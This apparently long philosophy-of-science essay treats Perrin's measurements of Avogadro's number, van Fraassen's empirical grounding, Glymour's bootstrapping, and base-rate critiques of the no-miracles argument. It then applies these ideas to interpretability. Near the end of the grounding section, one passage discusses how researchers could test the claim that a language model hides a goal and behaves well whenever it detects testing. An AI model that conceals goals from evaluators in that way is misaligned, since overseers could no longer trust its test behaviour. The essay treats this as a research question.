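The experiment measures W. To get N from W, Perrin had to assume, from the kinetic theory, that a grain and a molecule have the same average energy. He conceded that nobody could assert this without hesitation. The broader rule that energy is shared equally among all of a molecule's motions had already failed for specific heats. Perrin needed only the part of the rule about movement from place to place, but he was still relying on the theory he was testing. He also relied on Avogadro's hypothesis, as he acknowledged in his Nobel lecture, *Jean Baptiste Perrin*.

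The exponential pattern supports the gas law for grains but not the assumption about their energy. Grains with half the expected energy would also thin out exponentially, but twice as fast. The evidence for equal energies was that N came out close to the value from gas viscosity, which was measured without grains. N could easily have come out differently. It would have been near zero if the grains had stayed evenly spread, and enormous if they had all sunk to the bottom.

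### How far a grain wanders

Before 1905, several researchers had tried to test the kinetic theory by measuring the speed of the grains. The speeds they measured implied that the grains had about 1/100,000 of the energy the theory predicted. Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, explains that the measured speeds were too low because a grain changes direction so often that any path an observer can trace is far shorter than the real one. Albert Einstein avoided the problem in 1905 by asking only how far a grain ends up from where it started.

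His formula has two parts. The first describes random steps. Someone who tosses a coin before each step, and walks one metre left or right accordingly, will on average end up back at the start. But the average of the squared distance is 4 square metres after 4 steps and 100 after 100 steps. For a grain that moves at random along a line, the mean square displacement likewise grows in proportion to the time t:

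mean square displacement = 2Dt

The diffusion coefficient D measures how fast the grains spread. To find it, Einstein used the balance in a settled suspension, where as many grains drift up by diffusion as sink under gravity. Stokes's law gives the friction on a sinking sphere of radius a in a liquid of viscosity η. Combining it with the gas law for grains gives D = RT/(6πηaN), and so

mean square displacement = RTt / (3πηaN)

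Take a grain with a radius of 0.5 micrometres, in water at 20 °C with a viscosity of 0.001 pascal-seconds. With the modern value of N, the mean square displacement along one axis in 30 seconds is

(2,436 × 30) / (3π × 0.001 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 6.02 × 10²³) = 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres

The square root is about 5 micrometres, or ten times the grain's radius. In two minutes, four times as long, the grain typically gets only twice as far.

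Perrin ran the formula backwards. Bigg, in *A Visual History of Jean Perrin’s Brownian Motion Curves*, describes how he and his student Dabrowski worked with a device that let the observer see the grains and a sheet of squared paper at the same time. One man called out every 30 seconds, the other marked where the grain was, and they regularly swapped places. For grains with a radius of 0.367 micrometres, the root-mean-square horizontal displacement in 30 seconds was 7.84 micrometres. This covers two directions, so the mean square along one of them is half of 7.84², or 30.7 square micrometres. If the water was at 20 °C, then

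N = (2,436 × 30) / (3π × 0.001 × 0.367 × 10⁻⁶ × 30.7 × 10⁻¹²) = 68.8 × 10²²

which is also the figure Perrin reported for this set of grains.

This calculation assumes that the motion is completely irregular, which Perrin checked. He shifted 500 displacements to a common starting point, and their ends were scattered around it as expected for random motion. The calculation also relies on Stokes's law, which treats water as a continuous fluid, although under the theory being tested water is made of separate molecules. Perrin defended the law by comparing its results with measurements of the same grains that did not depend on it. For the grains in his 13,000-grain series, applying the law to their sinking speed gave a radius of 0.213 micrometres, and counting the grains in a known mass gave 0.212.

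The displacement calculation also relies on the gas law and the assumption of equal energy, through the diffusion coefficient D. Perrin pointed out that the formula for D follows from Stokes's law and the law for how the particles thin out with height, so once the height experiment had succeeded, it would have been surprising if the displacements had disagreed. Comparing the two results is still a check on the measurements, because the height calculation uses the cube of the particles' radius and the displacement calculation uses the radius itself. If Perrin had measured the radius 3 per cent too small, his value for Avogadro's number, N, would have been about 9 per cent too high from the heights but only 3 per cent too high from the displacements.

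Victor Henri had made the first precise test of Einstein's formula in 1908 by filming the motion, and his results clearly conflicted with it. Perrin thought Henri's method was correct and never found out what had gone wrong. He was struck by how readily people then assumed that Einstein's theory must rest on some unsupported hypothesis. In a November 1909 letter to Perrin, which Bigg quotes, Einstein admitted that he would have thought such precise measurements impossible.

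### Thirteen routes to one number

Near the end of *Atoms*, Perrin collected values of N from thirteen kinds of measurement, many of them by other people:

| Source of the value | N (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Grains: thinning with height | 68.3 |
| Grains: displacement | 68.8 |
| Grains: rotation | 65 |
| Grains: diffusion | 69 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near the critical point | 75 |
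| Blue of the sky | 60 (?) |
| Light from hot bodies | 64 |
| Charge on tiny spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity: charge on the particles | 62.5 |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 60 |

The question mark is Perrin's. The critical point is the temperature and pressure at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. There, chance variations in density become large enough to scatter light.

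The helium method comes closest to counting atoms. Radium emits alpha particles, which are charged helium atoms, and each one makes a visible flash when it hits a suitable screen. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the particles and found that a gram of radium emits 34 billion a second, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year. Other measurements showed that the same amount of radium produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium a year. A gram-molecule of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much, so it contains about 62 × 10²² atoms. Marie Curie and André Debierne got 65 × 10²² from a similar experiment with polonium.

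Perrin settled on N = 68.5 × 10²² and used it to calculate the mass of a hydrogen atom and the charge of an electron. He divided the 1.008 grams in a gram-atom of hydrogen by N to get 1.47 × 10⁻²⁴ grams for one atom. Releasing a gram-atom of hydrogen by electrolysis takes a known electric charge, and dividing that charge by N gives the charge of one electron, about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern values are 1.67 × 10⁻²⁴ grams and 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Perrin's figures are about 12 per cent too low because his N was about 14 per cent too high.

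The highest value in the table is a quarter larger than the lowest, and eleven of the thirteen are above the modern value. Three of the four methods that used grains gave values between 68 and 69, much closer to one another than to the modern value, and this agreement led Perrin to trust them too much. But an error of 14 per cent hardly matters to the question of whether molecules exist. Someone who rejected molecules had no reason to expect that measurements of the colour of the sky and of the helium from radium would give numbers even within a factor of a thousand of each other.

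### Who changed their minds

Ostwald accepted atoms in the fourth edition of his chemistry textbook (preface dated November 1908) because physicists had isolated and counted ions in gases, and because Brownian motion agreed with the kinetic theory. Perrin published his table of thirteen values years later, so it can't have persuaded Ostwald. The chemist Walther Nernst came to accept the theory more gradually. He wrote in one edition of his own textbook that it was beginning to lose its hypothetical character, and in a later edition that it had done so.

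The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had long regarded atoms as a convenient hypothesis. In 1912 he declared that the chemist's atom was now a reality. He was most impressed that entirely different methods gave matching numbers.

Mach, whose objection had never depended on measurements, still did not accept atoms. In a dispute with Max Planck in 1910, he wrote that if belief in atoms was so essential to physicists, he would rather not be considered a physicist.

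### Common causes and rival causes

Philosophers have drawn very different lessons from the episode. Van Fraassen even rejects the usual story that Perrin set out to prove that molecules exist. Wesley Salmon, who accepts it, reads the argument as an inference to a common cause. If two houses on a street lose power at the same moment, a fault in the cable they share is a better explanation than two separate faults. More exactly, C is a common cause of A and B if it accounts for the link between them, so that

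P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

In Perrin's case, A and B are the results of two experiments, and C is the fact that matter consists of molecules, with N of them in each gram-molecule. In a passage that Mayo quotes, Salmon says that without molecules the agreement would be "an utterly astonishing coincidence".

The equation requires that, given C, the remaining errors are unrelated. That is plausible between the grain experiments and the radioactivity experiments, but not among the four grain experiments, which share a theory and several measurements and all gave values that were too high. Those four should count as fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. The same problem comes up when two interpretability methods agree about a feature but rely on the same assumptions.

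Nancy Cartwright draws a more limited conclusion. She thinks that a theory's success in explaining things is never a reason to believe its laws, but that accepting a causal explanation means accepting that the cause exists. If the leaves of her lemon tree have turned yellow because water has collected around its roots, there must be water there. Perrin was not sure of every model he used, so any one result could have been an artefact of a faulty experiment. Cartwright thinks it would have been too great a coincidence for thirteen artefacts to agree, so Perrin could infer the most probable cause without believing a whole theory of molecules.

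In *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence*, Mayo (1986) objects that the agreement rules out chance but not other causes. If a halo appeared around someone's head in every photograph, whichever camera was used, pinholes in the film could hardly explain it, but a mirror or a stained-glass window behind the person could. Before inferring a particular cause, Mayo requires evidence that would be very likely if that cause was at work and very unlikely if it was not. She argues that Perrin's statistics meet the second requirement. If currents in the water or vibrations of the table had moved the grains, neighbouring grains would tend to have moved together. Instead, each grain moved independently, and the displacements followed the bell curve that Einstein had predicted.

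Mayo is right that agreement alone does not identify the cause, and the bell curve doesn't either, because any rapid and independent kicks would produce one. To show that the kicks came from molecules, Perrin also had to show that their strength matched what the theory of gases implied, which required comparing values of N.

Peter Achinstein reconstructs the argument with probabilities. He thinks that earlier estimates of N, together with experiments that had ruled out outside causes of Brownian motion, already made molecules more likely than not. Perrin's result then raised the probability further. To take invented numbers, suppose that the probability of molecules was 0.6 beforehand, and that a value of N near the expected one had a probability of 0.5 if they exist and 0.01 if they do not. The new probability is

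(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.99

A sceptic could reject the starting probability, as Ostwald certainly would have a few years earlier, but someone who started at 0.05 would still end up at 0.72. The 0.01 matters most, because if some other process could easily produce the same value of N, the result would be weak evidence, however strongly someone already believed in molecules. Achinstein's account therefore needs what Mayo asks for, a reason to think that the evidence would be unlikely if molecules did not exist.

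### Two ways for a result to hold up

Coko's *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories* separates two patterns of evidence that philosophers often treat as one. A result is robust if it stays the same when the experimenter changes the conditions, and multiply determined, or concordant, if independent procedures lead to it. Perrin's value for N was robust because it hardly changed when he replaced gamboge with a resin called mastic, or water with glycerine. It was also multiply determined, because his grains and Rutherford's alpha particles gave matching values.

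Perrin got similar values of N with different grains and liquids, which helped him rule out the possibility that N depended on something peculiar to gamboge or water. But changing the liquid could not reveal an error in his assumption that grains and molecules have equal energies, since he made that assumption every time. Only a method that did not rely on the assumption, such as counting alpha particles, could reveal such an error.

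Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, also shows that Perrin planned from early on to rely on concordance. In 1901, before he had studied Brownian motion, Perrin wrote that the kinetic theory's ability to explain familiar facts proved little, because physicists had designed it to explain them. He thought the argument would be much stronger if unrelated phenomena gave similar values for the size and number of molecules. Coko reports that Robert Hudson reads the table differently. Hudson thinks Perrin had one very reliable method, measuring how the grains thin out with height, and used it to check the others. That method would have made a poor standard, since the modern value is closer to the results from helium than to the results from the grains.

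### What N counts

In a 2020 book, George Smith and Raghav Seth treat Perrin's work as theory-mediated measurement. They argue that he measured the average energy of the grains but presupposed that molecules had the same energy. Between 1908 and 1913, that presupposition looked increasingly doubtful, because measurements using alpha particles, ions and the light from hot bodies gave lower values of N. Robert Millikan's experiments with charged oil drops gave 60.6 in 1913. Smith and Seth nevertheless regard Perrin's work as a model of its kind. When a theory connects something measurable to something that can't be measured directly, scientists can refine the measurements, bring in other theories, and see whether the values stabilize and converge. A mismatch is also useful because it shows which assumption needs work.

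This account fits the numbers better than treating the evidence as thirteen independent measurements. It explains how the evidence could be strong even though Perrin's own value was 14 per cent too high, and why his values needed correction by methods that did not involve grains. It also separates the decision to believe in molecules from the decision to rely on Perrin's value of N. By 1913 physicists had good grounds to believe in molecules, but they could rely on his value only where an error of 10 or 15 per cent was acceptable.

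Seth has also pointed out that numerical agreement by itself establishes only that N is a conversion factor linking different phenomena. James Joule and others had found such a factor for heat and work. However they turned motion into heat, warming a kilogram of water by one degree always took the same amount of work, equal to that done by a 428-kilogram weight falling one metre. Nobody concluded from this that heat comes in pieces. Perrin noticed that N could be treated in the same way. Eliminating it from his thirteen equations would leave twelve that mention only observable things. A physicist could then use the brightness of a furnace to predict how fast grains of gamboge spread through water, without mentioning molecules.

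The evidence that N is a number of separate things has to come from the details of the experiments. Alpha particles arrive one at a time, and an observer can count the flashes they make. Electric charge comes in multiples of a smallest unit. The grains move irregularly, which is hard to explain if water is continuous, because a continuous liquid could divide up and even out its motion without limit. Ostwald cited the counting of ions and the motion of the grains as his reasons for changing his mind.

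## The case for waiting until a posit is tied to measurement

A year before he accepted atoms, Ostwald stated roughly what he was waiting for. He wrote in 1907 that a hypothesis could gain a higher standing once it became definite and measurable, as the philosopher Stathis Psillos points out in a chapter of *Bas van Fraassen's Approach to Representation and Models in Science* (Gonzalez, 2014).

Van Fraassen has given the fullest modern account of that demand, which he calls empirical grounding. A theory is empirically grounded when scientists can determine every significant quantity in it from measurements, and different ways of determining the same quantity agree. A quantity that nobody could determine this way is an obstacle to accepting the theory.

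### Newton's critics

Van Fraassen finds an early case in the reception of Isaac Newton's physics. Followers of Descartes complained that Newton had filled physics with hidden qualities such as mass and force, when all that anyone measures directly is lengths and times. Newton's defenders replied by showing how to measure mass. One device for doing so, the Atwood machine, has two weights M and m on a cord over a pulley. If friction and the weight of the pulley are negligible, the heavier one falls with acceleration

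a = g(M − m) / (M + m)

where g is the acceleration of free fall. If it falls at half the rate of free fall, M must be three times m, and the observer has needed only a ruler and a clock.

The calculation relies on Newton's laws, so a Cartesian who rejected those laws had no reason to regard the answer as a ratio of masses. Van Fraassen thinks no science could satisfy such a critic, because evidence bears on a theory only with the help of theory. But a critic can fairly ask for a procedure that counts as measuring mass if the theory is right. Van Fraassen thinks physicists still apply this standard. Some versions of quantum mechanics add hidden variables, unobserved quantities that settle what the standard theory leaves to chance, and physicists mostly ignore them until somebody suggests an experimental test.

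### Weyl's two conditions

Van Fraassen takes his criterion from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who set out two conditions in 1927:

- **Determinability:** for every significant quantity, there must be conditions under which measurements fix its value.
- **Concordance:** all the ways of fixing that value in a given case must give the same result.

Scientists may use the theory's own equations to calculate the value from the measurements, and usually they have to. Van Fraassen also allows for ideal instruments of unlimited precision, so a quantity does not fail the test merely because today's instruments are too imprecise.

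A physicist can test whether a quantity is determinable by changing it on paper and checking whether anything measurable changes with it. For example, the kinetic theory's equation for the pressure of a gas, pV = ⅓Mc², contains the gas's total mass M and the speed of its molecules c, but not the number of molecules or the mass of each. Suppose one physicist thinks a container holds a certain number of molecules, and another thinks it holds twice as many, each half as heavy. They agree on the total mass, so they calculate the same speed and the same pressure. With this equation alone, no measurement could show which of them was right about the number and mass of the molecules, although the speed was determinable.

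Dumas's sulphur vapour is an example of failed concordance, since its density and its specific heat gave different atomic weights.

### Glymour's safeguard

If scientists use a theory to interpret the measurements that support it, they may be arguing in a circle. Dalton assumed that water was HO and calculated the atomic weight of oxygen from the proportions of hydrogen and oxygen by weight. Those proportions could never have counted against the formula, because if water had contained 5 or 11 grams of oxygen for each gram of hydrogen, he would have kept the formula and given oxygen a weight of 5 or 11.

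The philosopher Clark Glymour excluded such cases by adding a condition that the same measurements could have come out differently and, given the same theoretical connections, refuted the hypothesis. He called the method bootstrapping because scientists use a theory to help test that same theory.

In van Fraassen's version, the theory T is a set of equations and the evidence E is a set of measured values. E is relevant evidence for a hypothesis H if there are some alternative values E′, and some part of the theory T′, such that

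1. T, E and H have a solution in common.
2. T′ and E′ have a solution in common.
3. Every solution of T′ and E is also a solution of H.
4. No solution of T′ and E′ is a solution of H.

In other words, the actual readings agree with the hypothesis, and other readings were possible that would have ruled it out.

Van Fraassen illustrates this with the gas law PV = RT and some invented readings. The hypothesis is that one constant R fits them all.

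| Reading | P | V | T | R = PV/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Second, as found | 3 | 1 | 15 | 0.2 |
| Second, as it might have been | 3 | 1 | 11 | 0.27 |

The two actual readings fix R at 0.2. (Van Fraassen prints 5, which is T/PV, but the argument works with either number.) If the second temperature had been 11, no value of R would have fitted both readings, and the law would have been false. T′ can be empty here because testing the law against the readings requires no other part of the theory.

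The first reading measures R but doesn't test the law, because any values of P, V and T give some value for R. The law is tested by the second reading, which must give the same R if the law holds. Van Fraassen concedes that Glymour's condition may not exclude every kind of circularity.

### What Perrin achieved, according to van Fraassen

By 1908, physicists had connected the quantities of the kinetic theory so closely that a value for one more of them would fix the rest. Perrin found that value by counting grains at different heights, then got a matching one from Einstein's formula for the grains' displacements. Van Fraassen credits Perrin with completing a century of work on making atomic theory measurable, but denies that he proved atoms real.

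He points out that Perrin assumed from the start that matter consists of particles, rather than testing it, and relied on this assumption when he treated a grain as a giant molecule. Perrin also modeled molecules as perfectly hard, perfectly elastic balls. Physicists already knew that this was at best an approximation, since perfect hardness and perfect elasticity contradict each other and research on radioactivity was uncovering structure inside the atom. Perrin's success therefore could not have shown that his theory was true, because the theory was already known to be false.

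Van Fraassen must also account for what scientists themselves said. The speech at Perrin's Nobel ceremony in 1926, for example, credited him with ending the long struggle over whether molecules exist. Van Fraassen answers that working scientists seldom distinguish between believing a theory and judging that it points the right way for research, so such a remark could express either. On his reading, Perrin put an end to the idea that physics might do better with a rival to atomic models.

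Van Fraassen's own position goes beyond waiting, since he thinks a scientist can accept even a fully grounded theory without believing what it implies about unobservable things. But people can adopt his criterion without going that far, by requiring that a posit be grounded before they believe in it.

### Replies

Penelope Maddy takes roughly that view. In *On the question of realism* (2020), she holds that atoms belonged to the best scientific theory before Perrin's experiments but were not fully confirmed until after them. Before then, the evidence was that atomic theory as a whole explained and predicted a great deal, but scientists had no way to detect the molecules themselves. Perrin detected their random motion through the movements of the grains he observed. Maddy quotes his remark that the sceptical position had been legitimate and no doubt useful.

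Maddy thinks Perrin established that matter consists of particles and that they move at random, but not that every detail of the theory was correct. In her view, everyone recognised that the billiard balls were an idealisation. She remarks that if using idealisations were enough to prove van Fraassen right, there would have been nothing to debate.

Maddy also notes that van Fraassen finds no fault with Perrin's experiments or with how scientists used atoms afterwards. He objects only to how those scientists described what Perrin had shown. She can't see what further question he is asking, or what method could answer it, and concludes that she and van Fraassen are not in direct conflict.

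Her answer deals well with the billiard balls, but less directly with the point that Perrin assumed particles from the start. Glymour's condition helps with that point, because Perrin's values of N could have clashed with one another and with the value from gas viscosity, as van Fraassen himself stresses. Scientists can assume a hypothesis to find out whether it leads to contradictions, so Perrin's results can still be evidence for particles even though he began by assuming them.

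Achinstein replies that Perrin's results made the existence of molecules more probable, once experimenters had ruled out other causes of Brownian motion. Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, point out that he does not extend this argument to unobservable entities in general, so each one needs its own experiments.

Van Fraassen is surprised that Achinstein starts by giving the existence of atoms a probability of at least one half, and takes this as a sign that Perrin was not addressing an open question. But someone whose confidence that atoms exist rises from 60 to 99 per cent has still learned something about whether they do.

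Psillos objects that van Fraassen treats grounding as an end in itself, whereas scientists measure a theory's quantities to find out whether the theory is true. Weyl shared that view of measurement. He wrote that when accurate measurements agree, "the basic theories are confirmed", and he counted atomic theory among the successes. Van Fraassen can use Weyl's conditions without accepting his conclusion, but he needs to give a reason for not accepting it. Psillos also argues that by about 1912 nobody could reasonably call the molecular theory superior to its rivals without also calling it probably true.

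Chen and Hricko take the middle position that Perrin's work justified only a minimal belief in discrete, unobservable particles. They argue that if experimenters can determine how many of something there are in a given amount of a substance, they have good reason to think that it is real and comes in separate pieces. In their view, Perrin's work doesn't support the kinetic theory, because he used the theory as a tool for finding the number.

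Chen and Hricko are right to limit the belief to particles, but their argument for it is incomplete, because N could have a definite value without counting anything, as Joule's conversion factor does. They also go too far in denying the kinetic theory any support. If scientists use a theory to interpret several measurements, and the measurements agree when they could have disagreed, then the parts of the theory they used have passed a test.

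### Would the criterion have held research back?

In 1836, Dumas proposed erasing the word "atom" from chemistry. Cannizzaro published the method that made sense of Dumas's own vapour density measurements 22 years later. If all chemists had taken Dumas's advice, they might never have developed that method. Requiring that a posit be measurable before anyone uses it can therefore discourage the research needed to measure it.

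Van Fraassen's answer is that scientists faced with an ungrounded quantity, which they cannot simply drop, should enrich the theory. They should add assumptions that connect the quantity to something they can measure. The kinetic theory developed in this way. Maxwell added an account of how molecules that pass between layers of moving gas cause friction, which led to the equation

viscosity = 0.31 × density × mean speed × mean free path

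The mean free path is the average distance that a molecule travels between collisions. Air at room temperature has a viscosity of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds and a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, and according to the theory its molecules move at about 460 metres per second. The mean free path is then

(1.8 × 10⁻⁵) / (0.31 × 1.2 × 460) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ metres

or about a tenth of a micrometre.

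Clausius and Maxwell next assumed that molecules are spheres, which connected the mean free path to their diameter and number. That still left two unknowns in one equation, because a few large molecules can give the same mean free path as many small ones. Perrin provided another connection by assuming that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule.

Every added assumption could have been false, but it also gave experimenters something new to check. Van Fraassen points out that the bare claim that matter consists of atoms is not tested at all. It assumes less than the kinetic theory and so is less likely to be wrong, but an experimenter can't calculate anything from it.

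This answer works if the criterion applies to accepting a theory and not to pursuing it. Dumas had good reason to withhold belief from the atomic weights of 1836, but no good reason to tell chemists to stop using atoms. But the defenders of any theory can promise to enrich it later. Ostwald's rival programme, which explained everything through energy, kept adding new kinds of energy for particular cases, and van Fraassen regards these additions as ad hoc. Scientists can often tell a good addition from a bad one only afterwards, by whether it leads to measurements that agree.

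The criterion also doesn't specify how closely measurements must agree. Van Fraassen asks for agreement within appropriate margins of error, but scientists have to judge what is appropriate. In 1870 the physicist William Thomson estimated N in four ways and concluded that atoms very probably existed, but Psillos reports that this did little to weaken the opposition.

### A checklist for features and goals

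Van Fraassen's examples come from physics and chemistry, but his criterion can be applied to neural networks. A claim that a network contains a certain feature or goal would have to meet four requirements:

- It names a quantity, such as how active the feature is on a given input or how much the goal affects a choice.
- It specifies what to measure, and which assumptions lead from the measurement to the quantity.
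- The same measurement, interpreted with the same assumptions, could have refuted it.
- Other ways of determining the quantity give the same value.

Exact access to activations does not guarantee any of these. In the XOR network described earlier, two incompatible algorithms passed the same tests, so those tests did not determine which one the network used.

An invented claim could meet all four: a language model keeps track of how many brackets a text has opened but not yet closed, and its activations along one direction are proportional to that number. If a text with two open brackets scores 3 along this direction and a text with four scores 6, each bracket adds 1.5. If the second text scored 5 instead, no constant amount per bracket would fit both texts, and the claim would be false. Researchers could measure the amount per bracket a second way, by artificially raising the score until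 the model closes one bracket too many. If this also takes about 1.5, the two values agree.

Researchers can easily fail the third requirement without noticing. Suppose they use 100 texts to look for the bracket direction in a layer with 4,000 neurons. With so many neurons to combine, they can almost always find a direction that gives those texts any scores they like, just as any single reading of a gas gives some value of R. So they have to test the direction on new texts.

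By contrast, the claim that a model has a hidden goal, which it conceals whenever anyone tests it, could not meet the requirements as stated. It specifies no quantity to measure, and one would also expect a model with no such goal to behave well in tests. The claim may still be true, and researchers could make it more specific by adding that a particular direction in the model's activations represents whether it is being tested, and that the model acts on the goal when the score along that direction is low. They could then lower the score during a test and measure how often the model's behaviour changes. If it never changed, the more specific claim would be false, but the original claim could still be true, since the model might recognise tests in some other way.

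## The case for accepting a posit because it explains so much

By 1895 nobody had closely measured the number or size of atoms, but many scientists believed in them because they explained a wide range of facts and no rival explained all of those facts. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation.

### Inference to the best explanation

The inference runs as follows:

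1. Some fact needs explaining.
2. A certain hypothesis would explain it, if that hypothesis were true.
3. No available rival would explain it as well.
4. So the hypothesis is probably true, at least approximately.

The philosopher Peter Lipton, who worked out this kind of inference most fully, studied the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s. In 1846 childbed fever killed 11.4 per cent of the mothers in the hospital's first division and 2.7 per cent in its second. Bad air over the city could not explain the difference, because both divisions shared it. But medical students worked only in the first division, often straight after dissecting corpses. Semmelweis inferred that they carried some invisible matter on their hands. He had them wash in chlorinated lime, and by 1848 the first division's death rate was about 1.3 per cent.

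Lipton took the "best" explanation to be the one that would give the most understanding if it were true, which he called the loveliest. He argued that if "best" meant most probable, inference to the best explanation would just mean believing whatever is most probable. The inference works only if lovely explanations also tend to be probable, and that depends on what makes them lovely. Dalton's formula for water, HO, was simpler than H₂O but wrong. Explaining many facts is a better sign of truth than simplicity, because each additional fact is another chance for a false hypothesis to fail.

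The third premise mentions only available rivals, and the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of.

### The no-miracles argument

Hilary Putnam applied the same reasoning to science as a whole. In 1975 he wrote that realism, the view that mature scientific theories are typically true and their posits typically exist, is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out the argument in steps much like these:

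1. Scientific theories are very successful at predicting things that nobody had yet observed.
2. If the theories were far from the truth, this success would be a miracle.
3. If they are roughly true, the success is what anyone would expect, and an ordinary explanation is better than a miracle.
4. So our best theories are approximately true, and the things they posit are real.

People who make this case cite the theory of relativity, which satellite navigation depends on. According to the theory, a clock on a navigation satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground. A radio signal travels about 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds. Engineers correct for the difference, and the system works.

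Putnam was trying to explain why scientific theories succeed, rather than particular events like the deaths Semmelweis investigated. Arthur Fine objected that this makes Putnam's argument circular, because calling realism the best explanation of that success will not persuade someone who doubts that good explanations are likely to be true. Others have pointed to successful theories whose posits turned out not to exist.

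### The base-rate problem

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson argued that the reasoning was invalid even if the second premise was correct. Suppose that scientists have proposed 10,000 theories and 1 per cent are true. True theories succeed 95 per cent of the time and false ones only 10 per cent. Then 95 of the 100 true theories succeed, and so do 990 of the 9,900 false ones. The probability that a successful theory is true is

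95 / (95 + 990) = 0.088

or about 9 per cent. False theories rarely succeed in this example, but there are so many of them that they still account for most of the successes.

Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, gives a medical example of the same mistake. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people, only about 2 per cent of those who test positive have the disease. Ignoring how common the disease is when interpreting a positive result is called the base-rate fallacy.

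Unlike doctors, who can find out how common a disease is, realists and their critics disagree about how common true theories are, so neither side can assume a figure without begging the question. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender suggest that this is why the two sides have talked past each other for so long.

Devitt (2019), in *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy*, replies that realists defend only well-established theories, which are a small and select group. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a theory must pass three independent tests, each with the same odds as before, the probability that it is true rises from 9 per cent to 90:

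(0.01 × 0.95³) / (0.01 × 0.95³ + 0.99 × 0.10³) = 0.90

But this requires the tests to be independent. If a false theory that passes the first test has an even chance of passing each of the others, because those tests resemble the first, the answer is only 26 per cent. A theory that explains a lot therefore deserves much more credit if the things it explains are unrelated, like Perrin's grains and Rutherford's alpha particles.

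Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the calculation treats theories as if scientists drew them at random, when scientists choose which theories to propose and may be good at choosing true ones. Nyström reports the standard answer, that a bias towards truth does not by itself set a minimum for the base rate. If one possible theory in a million is true, scientists who choose ten times better than chance will still be right only once in 100,000 attempts.

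### Using a field's record

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann found a way to set a minimum. They noticed that Putnam had written about the success of science, not the success of one theory, and that the share of theories that succeed is something people can observe. Call this share R. If true theories succeed at a rate s, false ones at a rate k, and a fraction b of all theories are true, then

R = bs + (1 − b)k

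and so

b = (R − k) / (s − k)

In Howson's kind of case, with b at 1 per cent, only about 11 per cent of theories succeed. If the record shows that 30 per cent succeed, while s and k stay at 95 and 10 per cent, then

b = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.2353

and the probability that a successful theory is true is

bs / R = (0.2353 × 0.95) / 0.30 = 0.745

So the argument can work in a field where most theories fail, but only if the success rate is well above what false theories alone would achieve. The table gives the probability that a successful theory is true for several values, with s fixed at 95 per cent.

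| Share of all theories that succeed (R) | False ones succeed 5% of the time | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| 30% | 88% | 75% | 42% |
| 60% | 97% | 93% | 84% |

To use the table, someone has to know R, which means counting the failures as well as the successes. Magnus and Callender thought it impossible to count, or even fairly sample, all the theories that scientists in the mature sciences have considered. Dyck, in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, is also pessimistic about a purely probabilistic version of the argument. Nyström grants that the data are often poor, but points out that a rough range for R may be enough. The range narrows as scientists test more theories. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, while 300 in 1,000 narrow it to between 27 and 33 per cent.

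Another question is why other theories' successes should count in favour of a new one. Florian Boge asks whether anyone would trust an unknown weather forecaster in ancient Greece just because some other Greek forecasters had done fairly well. Nyström argues that this example does not undermine the logic of the frequency argument, but it does show that the members of a field need to have more in common than their subject.

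Boge's other example, from *An argument against global no miracles arguments* (2018), is harder to answer. Nuclear physicists get successful predictions from models that contradict one another. Some models assume that the particles in a nucleus interact strongly, others that they hardly interact at all. Suppose that a field has ten such models, nine of them succeed, and at most one can be true. Then R is 90 per cent, but at least eight of the nine successes come from false models. Since there are nine or ten false models in total, k is at least 80 per cent. A realist could reply that several of the models are approximately true, each about a different aspect of the nucleus, but then a model could count as "approximately true" and still be wrong about how the particles behave.

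The record gives R but not k, and Dawid and Hartmann simply assume that k is small. Dieks, in *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, denies that critics have to accept this. Scientists keep adjusting their theories with methods that are good at producing successful predictions. If the method M is what produces success, it may do so equally well whether or not the theory is true:

P(success | true, M) = P(success | false, M)

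In that case s equals k, and success adds nothing to the probability of truth. In *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism*, Magnus cites Lipton and Richard Boyd for the opposing view that reliable methods depend on true background theories. For example, an astronomer relies on optics to correct for the bending of light in the atmosphere. But Dieks's empiricist needs to suppose only that the method works.

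This dispute may have no general solution, because nobody can test whether the methods of physics would also succeed in a universe without molecules. Researchers can run something close to that test on neural networks.

### Does a successful network represent its subject?

Two separate arguments apply this reasoning to AI. In the first, the network serves as the theory, and its success is evidence about how it represents its subject, such as proteins or the weather. In the second, the theory is a researcher's account of the network, and the account's success is evidence about the network.

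Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel made the first argument in 2024. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In a competition that compared predictions with laboratory measurements, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of most atoms, while the runner-up's was 2.8 ångströms. Rowbottom and his colleagues argue that AlphaFold would be very unlikely to do so well if it systematically misrepresented proteins.

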